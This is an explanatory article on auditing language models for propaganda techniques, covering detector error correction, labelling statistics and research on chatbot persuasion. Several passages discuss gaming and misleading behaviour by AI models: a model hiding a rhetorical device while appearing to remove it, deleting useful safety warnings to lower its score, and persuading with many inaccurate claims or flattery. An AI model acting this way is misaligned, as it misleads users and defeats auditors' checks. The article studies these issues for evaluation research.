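Chatbots often write in a role, such as a campaigner or a partisan columnist. If the model is still in that role when it checks its draft, the role could change its judgement. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, studied a related effect in six small open models from 2024, with about 4 to 9 billion parameters each.

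The researchers asked each model how likely it was to endorse a text, on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The model answered as a typical social media user, a left-leaning one or a right-leaning one. Half of the 7,730 tweets, all about the war in Ukraine, contained loaded language, name-calling, a slogan or an appeal to fear or prejudice. The other half contained no technique. A second test used 3,532 passages from the SemEval-2023 news corpus. The table shows the average scores estimated by the researchers' statistical model:

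| Role | Tweets without techniques | Tweets with techniques | News without techniques | News with techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 | 3.55 |

When the models played typical users, they endorsed tweets with propaganda techniques much less than tweets without them. When they played right-leaning users, this gap disappeared. For news, the gap was small when they played typical users, but as right-leaning users they endorsed news with the techniques more than news without them.

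The effect also varied by technique. For typical and left-leaning users, name-calling and slogans generally lowered tweets' scores the most. For right-leaning users, all four techniques raised the scores, and loaded language and appeals to fear or prejudice raised them the most.

These scores mix a reaction to the device with a reaction to the opinion. The researchers used equal numbers of tweets with and without name-calling but didn't match them by opinion, so the two groups may support different sides in the war. The right-leaning role may therefore have responded to the opinions rather than the name-calling. A cleaner test would present the same opinion twice, once as "traffic in the old town is heavy" and once as "a suffocating tide of cars pours into the old town".

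Endorsing a text is also different from detecting a technique in it. A campaigner can recognise a slogan and still repeat it, and a model in that role might do the same. Antelmi and colleagues did not ask the models to name techniques, and they caution that the exact ratings depend partly on the wording of the prompt.

The results still give an auditor a reason to remove the role before the check. If a model has written a speech as a party activist, it may apply the activist's standards when it checks the speech in the same conversation. Starting a new conversation without the role easily avoids this. Running the check with and without the role on a few dozen drafts would show whether the role affects the labels as well as the endorsements.

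### Prompts that promise introspection

Some methods with introspective names examine text the model did not write. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea from psychology that people infer their own attitudes by observing their own behaviour. Its prompt tells a model to list what each speaker in a conversation says and does, then infer the speakers' attitudes and decide whether anyone is manipulating the others.

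On 220 conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, GPT-4o's F1 for naming the types of manipulation rose from 0.34 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 0.37 with the new prompt. This small improvement is hard to interpret because the published precision was 0.31 and the recall 0.20, and an F1 cannot be higher than both if all three figures are averages of the same kind.

The two-step structure may still be worth trying on drafts. A model could first list every claim, warning and choice in a text, then decide which of them fit a definition. Listing the choices would at least draw attention to the sentence about gridlock in the congestion answer. But the *Survivor* experiment doesn't show that the method helps a model with its own text.

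### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test could combine the best features of these experiments:

1. Have at least four current models answer the same set of ordinary questions, and also write some texts in a role.
2. Have at least two people mark loaded language, appeals to fear and false dilemmas in every draft. They should see the user's question but not which model wrote the answer.
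3. Have every model check every draft in a fresh conversation, once with no author named, once with the label "you wrote this" and once with "another model wrote this". Both labels should sometimes be false, as in the experiment with story elements.
4. Have each model also check its own drafts in the conversation that produced them.
5. Compare recall and the false positive rate for each technique separately.

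The fifth step needs both recall and the false positive rate because a model could flag fewer fear appeals in its own drafts by flagging less of everything. Both measures would then fall, which suggests a stricter threshold for flagging. If recall fell while the false positive rate stayed the same, that would be better evidence that the model has trouble recognizing fear appeals in its own writing.

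The pattern of results would suggest different remedies:

| Result | Likely explanation | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses as much in other writers' texts | It is a weak detector in general | Improve the prompt or fine-tune the model |
| It misses more only in the same conversation | The drafting history affects its judgement | Check in a fresh conversation |
| It misses more only with the label "you wrote this" | The label makes it lenient | Hide the author |
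| It misses more in its own texts even when they are unsigned | The same habits shape its writing and its checking | Use a different model |

The number of instances of a device matters more than the number of drafts. Suppose a model flags 60% of false dilemmas in a fresh conversation and 50% in the original one. If each set-up used different examples, a researcher would need about 390 per set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model judged the same examples in both set-ups and changed its answer on a fifth of them, about 155 would be enough. But if only one sentence in 50 contains a false dilemma, finding 155 would mean labelling about 7,750 sentences. The researcher would probably have to add questions that tend to produce false dilemmas and report the results for those separately.

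The models should then revise their drafts using their own flags, and people should label the revised versions without knowing which version they are reading. A second check by the same model is not enough. When the models in Persuaficial made persuasion more subtle, detectors missed much more of it. A model revising its own draft might similarly hide a device without removing it. For example, "Either drivers pay, or the centre stays gridlocked for good" could become "Without a charge, it is difficult to see how congestion might ease", which still suggests there is no alternative.

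The annotators should also record what the revision removed. A model could get a perfect score for removing fear appeals by deleting every frightening sentence, including a warning against mixing bleach with ammonia. For comparison, each model should revise a second copy of every draft with no flags, only a general request to improve it. If both versions lose the same number of devices, the flags did not help the model remove them.

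## How far can a reported rate be trusted?

When a technique is rare, false alarms can make up most of the reported rate, even if the detector scored well in tests. An auditor can correct for the detector's known errors, but this requires human labels on the audited model's own text. For a rare technique, the correction can require more labels than estimating the rate from a hand count alone.

### A good F1 and a bad count

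The loaded-language classifier that Jose and colleagues trained had a precision and a recall of 0.80 in tests. They don't give the share of test sentences that contained loaded language, so suppose it was 500 out of 1,000. With a recall of 0.80, the classifier would have correctly flagged 400 of those 500. A precision of 0.80 means it would also have wrongly flagged 100 of the 500 sentences without loaded language, which is a false positive rate of 20%.

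The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 sentences from ordinary answers, of which 5% contain loaded language:

| | Balanced test | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the device | 500 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 17% |
| Rate the detector reports | 50% | 23% |
| True rate | 50% | 5% |

In the balanced test, the detector reports exactly the right rate because its 100 misses and 100 wrong flags cancel out. In the ordinary answers, it reports more than four times the true rate. The stricter threshold that Jose and colleagues used in their audit should have reduced wrong flags, but they don't say by how much.

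False positives distort the reported rate more when the auditor counts flagged answers instead of flagged sentences. With a false positive rate of 5% per sentence, a clean answer of 30 sentences has a 79% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95³⁰), if the errors are independent. At 1% per sentence, the chance is still 26%. Real errors tend to cluster. For example, an answer about earthquake safety may set off several false alarms, while a recipe sets off none. Clustering lowers the share of clean answers with a flag, but it makes the result depend more on the topics the auditor chose.

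### Correcting the rate

An auditor who knows how often the detector errs can use simple algebra to recover the true rate from the reported rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the detector's sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate).

The observed rate is the sum of correct and wrong flags:

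observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 that flags 6.5% of sentences:

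true = (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%

In 10,000 sentences, that means 160 correct flags and 490 wrong ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate from an imperfect grader overstates low true rates and understates high ones. For this detector, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%.

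The corrected estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the estimate would fall from 2% to 0.7%, and at 0.96 it would rise to 3.3%. Sensitivity matters much less, since changing it to 0.70 or 0.90 moves the estimate only to 2.3% or 1.8%.

Few audits measure specificity to within a percentage point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, used the correction with a specificity of 0.968, estimated from 91 correct decisions out of 94. The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 0.91 to 0.99, so the false positive rate could be from 1% to 9%.

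With even fewer labels, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The peer-review study sets such results to zero. That is reasonable for a headline figure, but an auditor should also publish the negative number, because it is a sign that the error rates are probably wrong for this text.

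The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags clean and loaded sentences equally often. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the observed rate by 1/J. On subtle rewrites of English news, GPT-4.1 Mini's implied false positive rate of 23% and recall of 31% give a J of 0.08. An error of one percentage point would then grow to about 12, and no formula can make an audit with such a detector reliable.

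### Why equal models can look different

The detector may also make more mistakes on one model's writing than on another's. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 0.80 on three models, but model A writes more urgent safety advice, which lowers the specificity on its text:

| Model | True rate | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.95 | 6.5% |
| B | 2% | 0.97 | 4.5% |
| C | 4% | 0.97 | 6.1% |

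A and B use the device equally often, but B looks better because its observed rate is two percentage points lower. C uses the device twice as often as A, yet its observed rate is still slightly lower than A's. C's observed rate would exceed A's only if its true rate were above 4.5%.

Correcting all three with the error rates measured on A would not help, because it would put B at −0.6% and C at 1.4%, both still below A's 2%.

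*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this problem, in which language models graded answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

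Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning that the comparison may be unfair, but a comparison can also be unfair when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind.

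### Combining human and machine labels

Other methods use human labels to measure the detector's net error directly, without first estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The best known is prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. In its simplest form:

estimate = machine rate on all the text + (human rate − machine rate) on a labelled sample

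Suppose a detector flags a technique in 6.5% of the sentences in a large collection. People label a random 1,000 sentences from the collection and find the technique in 2.0%, while the detector flags 6.6% of the same 1,000. The corrected estimate for the whole collection is 6.5 + (2.0 − 6.6) = 1.9%.

This works for any detector, however biased, as long as the labelled sentences are a random sample of the text under audit. But a poor detector can make the estimate noisier than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the machine rates by a weight chosen from the data. If the detector is nearly useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

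Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, also lets the auditor label some kinds of sentence more often than others. It works in four steps:

1. Choose sentences for human labelling with known probabilities. Every sentence must have some chance of selection.
2. Train a model to predict the human label from the machine label and any other useful information. Each sentence's prediction comes from a model trained on other sentences.
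3. For each labelled sentence, divide the prediction error (human label minus prediction) by the selection probability, and add the result to the prediction. Leave the other predictions unchanged.
4. Average the results, or use them to compare groups of texts.

Suppose the model predicts 0.25 for a flagged sentence that had a 0.1 probability of being selected for human review, and the reviewer finds no device. The corrected value is 0.25 + (0 − 0.25)/0.1 = −2.25. That value is meaningless for one sentence, but the average of the corrected values over all sentences is right.

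### How many labels are enough?

The next table shows how many human labels each method needs to estimate a true rate of 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The detector again has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The figures come from the variance formulas in Lee and colleagues and in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), plus the standard formula for sampling two groups separately. They assume independent sentences and a very large number of machine labels.

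| Method | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | about 3,400 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simplest form | about 2,000 |
| Human labels alone, no detector | about 750 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned weight | about 620 |
| Extra labels on flagged sentences | about 300 |

For a device this rare, two of the methods do worse than ignoring the detector. Lee and colleagues got a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat human labels alone.

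The correction can still save work if an auditor already has reliable error rates from similar text, because it remains valid when the propaganda technique becomes more or less common. By contrast, prediction-powered inference needs a new random sample from the text being audited.

According to Chen and colleagues, the tuned method saves a share of labels roughly equal to R², the squared correlation between the human and machine labels. For this detector, the saving is 18% at a true rate of 2%, 33% at 5% and 56% at 20%. Detectors therefore save the least labelling on rare techniques such as false dilemmas.

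The last row looks best, but it relies on very few cases. About 210 of the 300 labels would go to unflagged sentences, and a person labeling those would expect to find only one missed device. Finding none or two would change the estimate considerably. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that in one dataset with rare events, intervals from a method that also chooses which items to label missed the true value far too often. An auditor who uses this design should label more sentences than the formula requires.

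Finding no cases doesn't prove that a device is absent. If people label 300 random sentences and find no false dilemmas, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

A small sample of human labels is more useful when the rate being estimated is higher. Egami and colleagues used 100 human labels to estimate how much of a 500-item collection was misinformation. The machine labels were 78% accurate, but 95% intervals based on them alone contained the true rate in under 1% of trials. Intervals from design-based supervised learning, which also uses the human labels, contained it in 96%. That method's typical error was still 4.3 percentage points, which is tolerable for a rate near 50% but useless for a rate of 2%.

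### When the human labels are uncertain

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so they reproduce the annotators' standard, including any mistakes. In a check by Jose and colleagues, the detector's measured performance on clean articles depended on whose labels were used. Two experts read the same 100 Llama articles, and the detector passed 59 of the 65 that expert A labeled clean and all 58 that expert B labeled clean.

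The detector flagged 14.4% of Llama's neutral articles. Correcting this rate with expert A's labels gives about 6%, and with expert B's about 15%, so "between 6% and 15%, depending on whose labels are used" is more informative than any single figure. Annotators who label individual techniques often agree much less than these two experts did.

Annotators may also miss a larger share of cases when cases are rare. If they found only 70% of the real cases, a true rate of 2% would appear as 1.4%, and labelling more sentences would not correct the error. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) test remedies for this prevalence effect on a medical labelling platform. They recommend including more positive cases among the examples that annotators get feedback on, and asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

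### Thresholds and prompt wording

Raising the probability threshold reduces false alarms but makes the classifier miss more real cases. Suppose a stricter threshold changes the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 and the specificity from 0.95 to 0.99. On a balanced test set, F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.75. The stricter threshold is still better for an audit where 2% of sentences contain the device, because the share of flags that are correct rises from 25% to 55% and the tuned method saves 32% of human labels instead of 18%.

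Error rates measured at one threshold don't apply at another. The auditor should choose the threshold on separate data before seeing the models' results, then measure the errors at that threshold. If two models swap ranks at a slightly different threshold, the auditor should not report their order as a finding.

The wording of the prompt is another such choice for prompted detectors. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how these choices affect research conclusions. They had 18 models produce 13 million text labels across 37 tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

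The results were also easy to manipulate. In 94% of cases where the human labels showed no statistically significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Prompt style had almost no effect on the average risk of error. Results near the usual significance threshold were the least reliable.

Statistical corrections greatly reduced false findings, but they also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

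Updating the detector can also create an apparent trend. If an update raises the detector's specificity from 0.95 to 0.97, the observed rate falls from 6.5% to 4.5% even though the audited model hasn't changed. Auditors can catch this by saving old answers and running the new detector on them.

### Repeated answers are not independent

An audit with 200 prompts and ten answers to each has 2,000 answers, but much less information than 2,000 answers to different prompts. If one prompt is about a flood, all ten answers may contain warnings. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, measures the loss:

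design effect = 1 + correlation × (answers per prompt − 1)

With a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7. The 2,000 answers therefore carry about as much information as 540 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be almost twice as wide as one that assumes independence. Sentences from the same answer are related too, so treating each sentence as independent overstates precision even more.

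Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the uncertainty of Anthropic models' scores on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage in the calculation, rather than treating them as independent, tripled the standard error.

The simplest solution is to calculate a rate for each prompt and treat the prompts as the sample. Rewordings of a prompt belong in the same group as the original, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Extra answers make each prompt's rate more precise, but testing whether the result holds for other questions requires more prompts.

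To compare two models, an auditor should give both the same prompts and analyse the difference between them on each prompt. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision, because prompts that produce high rates in one model often do so in the other.

### How much error can each use tolerate?

| Use | Errors it can tolerate | Human labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | errors that are the same for every model | a sample from each model |
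| Tracking one model over time | errors that stay constant | a new sample for each version |
| Stating an absolute rate | errors measured precisely | hundreds of random sentences or more |
| Blocking a single answer | almost none | thousands of clean sentences |

Models can be ranked without knowing their true rates if the detector makes the same errors on every model. The observed rates then keep the right order, although the gaps shrink. Large gaps are fairly reliable, but a gap of one or two percentage points could come entirely from differences in the models' writing styles. The English rates in the DeepSeek comparison, 0.08% and 0.17%, are too low and too close together to rank the models.

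An update that makes a model's answers shorter or adds more safety warnings can change the detector's error rates, so the old rates are safe to reuse only while the model stays the same. Tracking one model still seems easier than comparing models from different companies, because style may differ less between versions of one model than between companies.

To state an absolute rate, such as "2% of sentences contain an appeal to fear", an auditor needs a random sample of the text and enough human labels for a useful margin of error. For a rare technique, it may take less work to report the human count and use the detector only to find examples.

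Blocking individual answers is the hardest use, because correcting the average rate doesn't show which flags are wrong. To wrongly block at most 1% of clean 30-sentence answers, the detector could flag only about one in 3,000 clean sentences, if errors are independent. Demonstrating that would take about 9,000 clean sentences without a single flag. Highlighting flagged sentences and letting a person decide is safer.

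### What an audit report should disclose

There is no settled standard for reporting such audits. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The following list draws on the recommendations of Fiedler, Miller, and Baumann and colleagues:

1. The exact versions of the audited model and the detector, with dates, settings and all prompts.
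2. The unit of counting, the threshold, and whether the auditor chose them before seeing the results.
3. The raw rate, the corrected rate and the correction method.
4. The detector's sensitivity and specificity for each device and each audited model, with the counts behind them.
5. The number of human labels, how the auditor selected the sentences, and how far the annotators agreed.
6. The number of prompts and of answers per prompt, with a confidence interval that treats prompts as the sample.
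7. Every detector, prompt and threshold tried, including those that gave a different result.
8. Whether the figures are meant to support a ranking, a trend, an absolute rate or decisions about single answers.

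## Does a low count mean the text is not manipulative?

A text can mislead readers without using any of the listed techniques, and honest advice can use several of them. In three large experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, the most effective approach was to supply many factual claims, which technique detectors do not count. Training a model to avoid the techniques can greatly lower the count in its articles, but nobody has shown that the articles also become less one-sided.

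### What the lists leave out

Suppose the chatbot gives a different invented answer to the question about a congestion charge:

A congestion charge is a fee for driving into a busy area at peak times. Cities that introduced one have usually recorded less traffic in the first year. Buses in the charging area became faster and more punctual. Air quality near the main roads improved. The council could spend the income on public transport.

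A careful annotator would probably mark nothing in the calm answer, so its rate would be 0%, compared with 50% of sentences in the first congestion answer. But the first answer mentioned the shopkeepers' objection and suggested help for disabled drivers and low-paid workers. The calm answer mentions no drawbacks, so readers learn less from it about the case against the charge.

Da San Martino and colleagues did not include card-stacking, the selective use of facts to favor one side, because annotators would have had to compare each article with outside sources. False claims in calm prose are not counted for the same reason.

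None of the 25 techniques covers flattery of the reader either, although the 2019 definition of name-calling covers flattering labels for the subject of a text. A compliment such as "You've clearly thought about this more carefully than most people" might make a user less critical of the advice that follows.

Some slant is visible only across many answers, even though each answer could be accurate and free of propaganda techniques. For example, a chatbot might mention the benefits of a congestion charge whenever someone asks about traffic, but never mention its cost when someone asks about household budgets.

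Scoring a text on more cues does not show whether its claims are true. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores texts on 15 dimensions, including propaganda, politeness, evidence and urgency. The evidence score rises when a text cites statistics or names its sources, whether or not the statistics are correct.

A technique count can miss much of what makes a text manipulative. In their propaganda prompt, Jose and colleagues asked for a passionate tone and only facts and arguments that supported the chosen view, with no mention of opposing perspectives. Their classifiers could detect the tone, but not whether a model had left out the other side.

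### Do the techniques change minds?

Technique labels describe a text, not its effect on readers. The annotation guide in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) tells annotators to judge whether a text seems intended to persuade, not whether it persuades them.

An early experiment found that model-written propaganda can persuade, but it did not test whether propaganda techniques were responsible. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns probably aligned with Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write three articles on each topic. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article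 and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda.

Two of GPT-3's eighteen articles never made the main claim. Leaving them out raised average agreement to 45.6%. If both averages give each topic equal weight, agreement was about 19 percentage points lower for those two articles than for GPT-3's other articles on the same topics. That gap is as large as the average effect of reading a GPT-3 article. Two articles are little evidence, but they suggest that much of the effect came from stating the claim, regardless of style.

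Jose and colleagues suggest that emotional language and appeals to national pride may explain why model-written propaganda is persuasive. They did not test readers, and Goldstein and colleagues did not count techniques, so neither study can confirm this explanation.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on what makes a chatbot persuasive. It reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models, run from December 2024 to May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most advanced models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

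Each model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and the information prompt told it to focus on facts and evidence. Others suggested a strategy, such as storytelling, moral reframing (linking the position to the listener's own values) or deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing).

The basic prompt moved opinions by 8.3 points on average and the information prompt by 10.6, which is 27% more. Moral reframing and deep canvassing moved opinions less than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. Across the eight prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its strength is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from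 0.09 to 0.99.

The extra claims were also less accurate, according to a version of GPT-4o with web search. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

| Model | Claims rated accurate, information prompt | Claims rated accurate, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
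| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The inaccuracy does not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

Supplying facts is not manipulation in itself. Google DeepMind's definition counts it as rational persuasion if the listener can weigh the facts. But GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, so roughly nine or ten of them would have been inaccurate. Few people could check that many claims during a conversation, and a technique detector would not flag the inaccurate ones unless their wording also used a propaganda technique.

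Hackenburg and colleagues did not run a technique detector on the conversations, so the information prompt may also have increased loaded language or fear appeals. The strategies they tested also differ from the techniques in the news corpora. The results show that a technique count leaves out an important source of persuasion, but they do not show that the techniques have no effect.

Format also affects persuasion. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. An audit that counts devices per sentence would miss this difference.

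### Can a count predict persuasion?

Some rhetorical devices persuade better than others on average, but a device's average effect is a poor guide to how persuasive a particular sentence is. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022) tested which types of political rhetoric are most persuasive. They wrote 336 arguments, one for each combination of 14 rhetorical elements, 12 British policy issues and two sides. Survey participants read the arguments in pairs and chose the more persuasive one.

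Blumenau and Lauderdale found that appeals to authority were among the most persuasive types of argument on average, while personal attacks and metaphors were the least persuasive. But persuasiveness varied much more within each type than between the types' averages, and some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments in the experiment. In a separate test, the arguments that people had judged more persuasive also changed other people's stated opinions more.

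A count that gives every device equal weight could rank texts in the wrong order. An article with ten insults would score higher than one with two well-chosen expert endorsements, even if the second article persuaded more readers. The DeepMind study counted manipulative cues and measured their effect on people, and it found no consistent link between the number of cues and the effect.

Rhetorical features can still help to predict persuasion. *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (2025) reports that adding labels for rhetorical strategies improved predictions of persuasiveness. Gong and colleagues found that their cue scores had some predictive value on four collections of English arguments, although the associations varied by topic and by the side argued.

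Gong and colleagues also do not treat every instance as equally important. Most of their scores use the formula

score = 1 − e^(−0.5 × r)

where *r* is the number of matching words or phrases per 100 tokens. Two matches give a score of 0.63 and eight give 0.98, so each further match adds less. The researchers chose this curve to suit the texts, not by measuring readers' reactions, but it is a useful reminder that the twentieth loaded phrase may matter less than the first. A raw count treats them the same.

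### When a fear appeal is good advice

A high count can be as misleading as a low one. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes anti-smoking campaigns that have shown pictures of damaged lungs and appealed to smokers' children. These messages fit the news corpora's definition of an appeal to fear.

Fear appeals also seem to work, at least modestly. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, people who saw a fear appeal scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than comparison groups. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Fear appeals worked better when the message assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. The researchers found no circumstances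 in which fear appeals backfired.

Other researchers are less convinced. Earlier meta-analyses disagreed, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which critics argue that frightened people become defensive. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

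Strong words can be accurate. Jose and colleagues present a sentence calling Pennsylvania's electoral map "one of the most gerrymandered" as a correct detection of exaggeration, but the phrase may be a fair description if it refers to the congressional map that the state's supreme court struck down in 2018. They acknowledge that description and exaggeration are hard to tell apart without context. Replacing an accurate strong word with a mild one can itself introduce a listed technique, minimisation, which makes something seem less serious than it is.

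One reason for auditors to flag even justified warnings is consistency. If they exempt the warnings they consider justified, the count will depend on their own opinions, and people are less likely to notice propaganda for views they share. A flag is also a reason to consider whether a calmer message would work as well. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies in which messages about the benefits of following health advice persuaded better than messages about the losses from ignoring it. The article also mentions ethical objections to frightening people on purpose, which apply even if the threat is real.

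An accurate warning can also have unwanted effects. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to show the danger of not vaccinating, increased the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

Flagging is hardest to justify when the count is used as a score, because a developer could then improve a model's rank by removing useful warnings. Readers of the results may also assume that every flag marks something dishonest.

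It therefore makes sense to flag justified warnings when describing a text, but not to penalise a model for them. A person could check whether each flagged warning is accurate, has a tone that suits the size of the risk, and tells the reader what to do. The auditor could then report unsupported and justified warnings separately.

### Training a model to write less propaganda

Jose and colleagues also tried to reduce the amount of propaganda a model writes. Instructing GPT-4o not to produce any had left its rate at 99%, so they retrained a model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 pairs of articles. Each pair had a neutral article and a propagandistic one on the same thesis. One was a human-written news article, and Llama wrote the other.

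They compared three training methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** uses only the neutral articles and trains the model to imitate them.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses both articles in each pair. It makes the neutral one more probable relative to the propagandistic one, using the original model as a reference point.
- **Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** trains the model to imitate the neutral article and adds a penalty. The penalty shrinks as the odds of the neutral article rise relative to those of the propagandistic one. For a text with probability *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*).

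The researchers then asked each version to write propaganda on 250 new theses:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Articles labelled propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

All three methods greatly reduced both figures. The original Llama averaged 2.2 to 2.6 techniques per article when asked for neutral news, so the ORPO version used no more techniques in "propaganda" than the original did in neutral news. But the two measures don't always agree. The detector labelled twice as many articles as propaganda for DPO as for SFT, although the DPO articles contained slightly fewer techniques. The counts are per article, so shorter articles could account for part of the drop.

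In a blinded check of 50 ORPO articles, one annotator labelled 49 free of propaganda and the other labelled all 50 free of it. This is good evidence that the ORPO articles no longer looked like propaganda to trained readers. But even if a reader finds no propaganda in 50 articles, the true rate could still be about 6%. The researchers did not report a similar check for the SFT and DPO versions.

### The detector on both sides of the experiment

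The same article-level detector helped to prepare the training data and then scored the result. It classified 1,000 human-written articles, half of the 2,000 training texts, as propaganda or non-propaganda, and this determined whether each was used as a good or a bad example. Llama wrote the other half, which were labeled according to the prompt.

If the detector wrongly treated an outlet's house style as a sign of propaganda, articles in that style would become bad examples, the model would learn to avoid the style, and its detector score would improve. The technique classifiers are not a fully independent test, because they were trained on many of the same articles as the detector.

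The blinded check makes it unlikely that the whole improvement is an artefact. But both annotators had helped to label some of the detector's training articles, so they may have used the same criteria for propaganda that the detector was trained on. They also judged whether each article was propaganda, not whether it left out relevant facts. A calm article that omitted every opposing argument could have passed both the detector and the annotators.

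### How a count can fall while the slant stays

Jose and colleagues did not use the detector's score directly as a training reward. If a developer did, the risk would be greater. The table shows how four possible changes to a one-sided article supporting the congestion charge would affect its technique count and its slant:

| Change | Technique count | Slant |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "a suffocating tide of cars" with "heavy traffic" | falls | stays nearly the same |
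| Replace "Either drivers pay, or the centre stays gridlocked for good" with "A charge would reduce congestion" | falls | stays nearly the same |
| Add the shopkeepers' objection in neutral words | stays the same | decreases |
| Quote a shopkeeper who says the charge will "strangle" the town | may rise | decreases |

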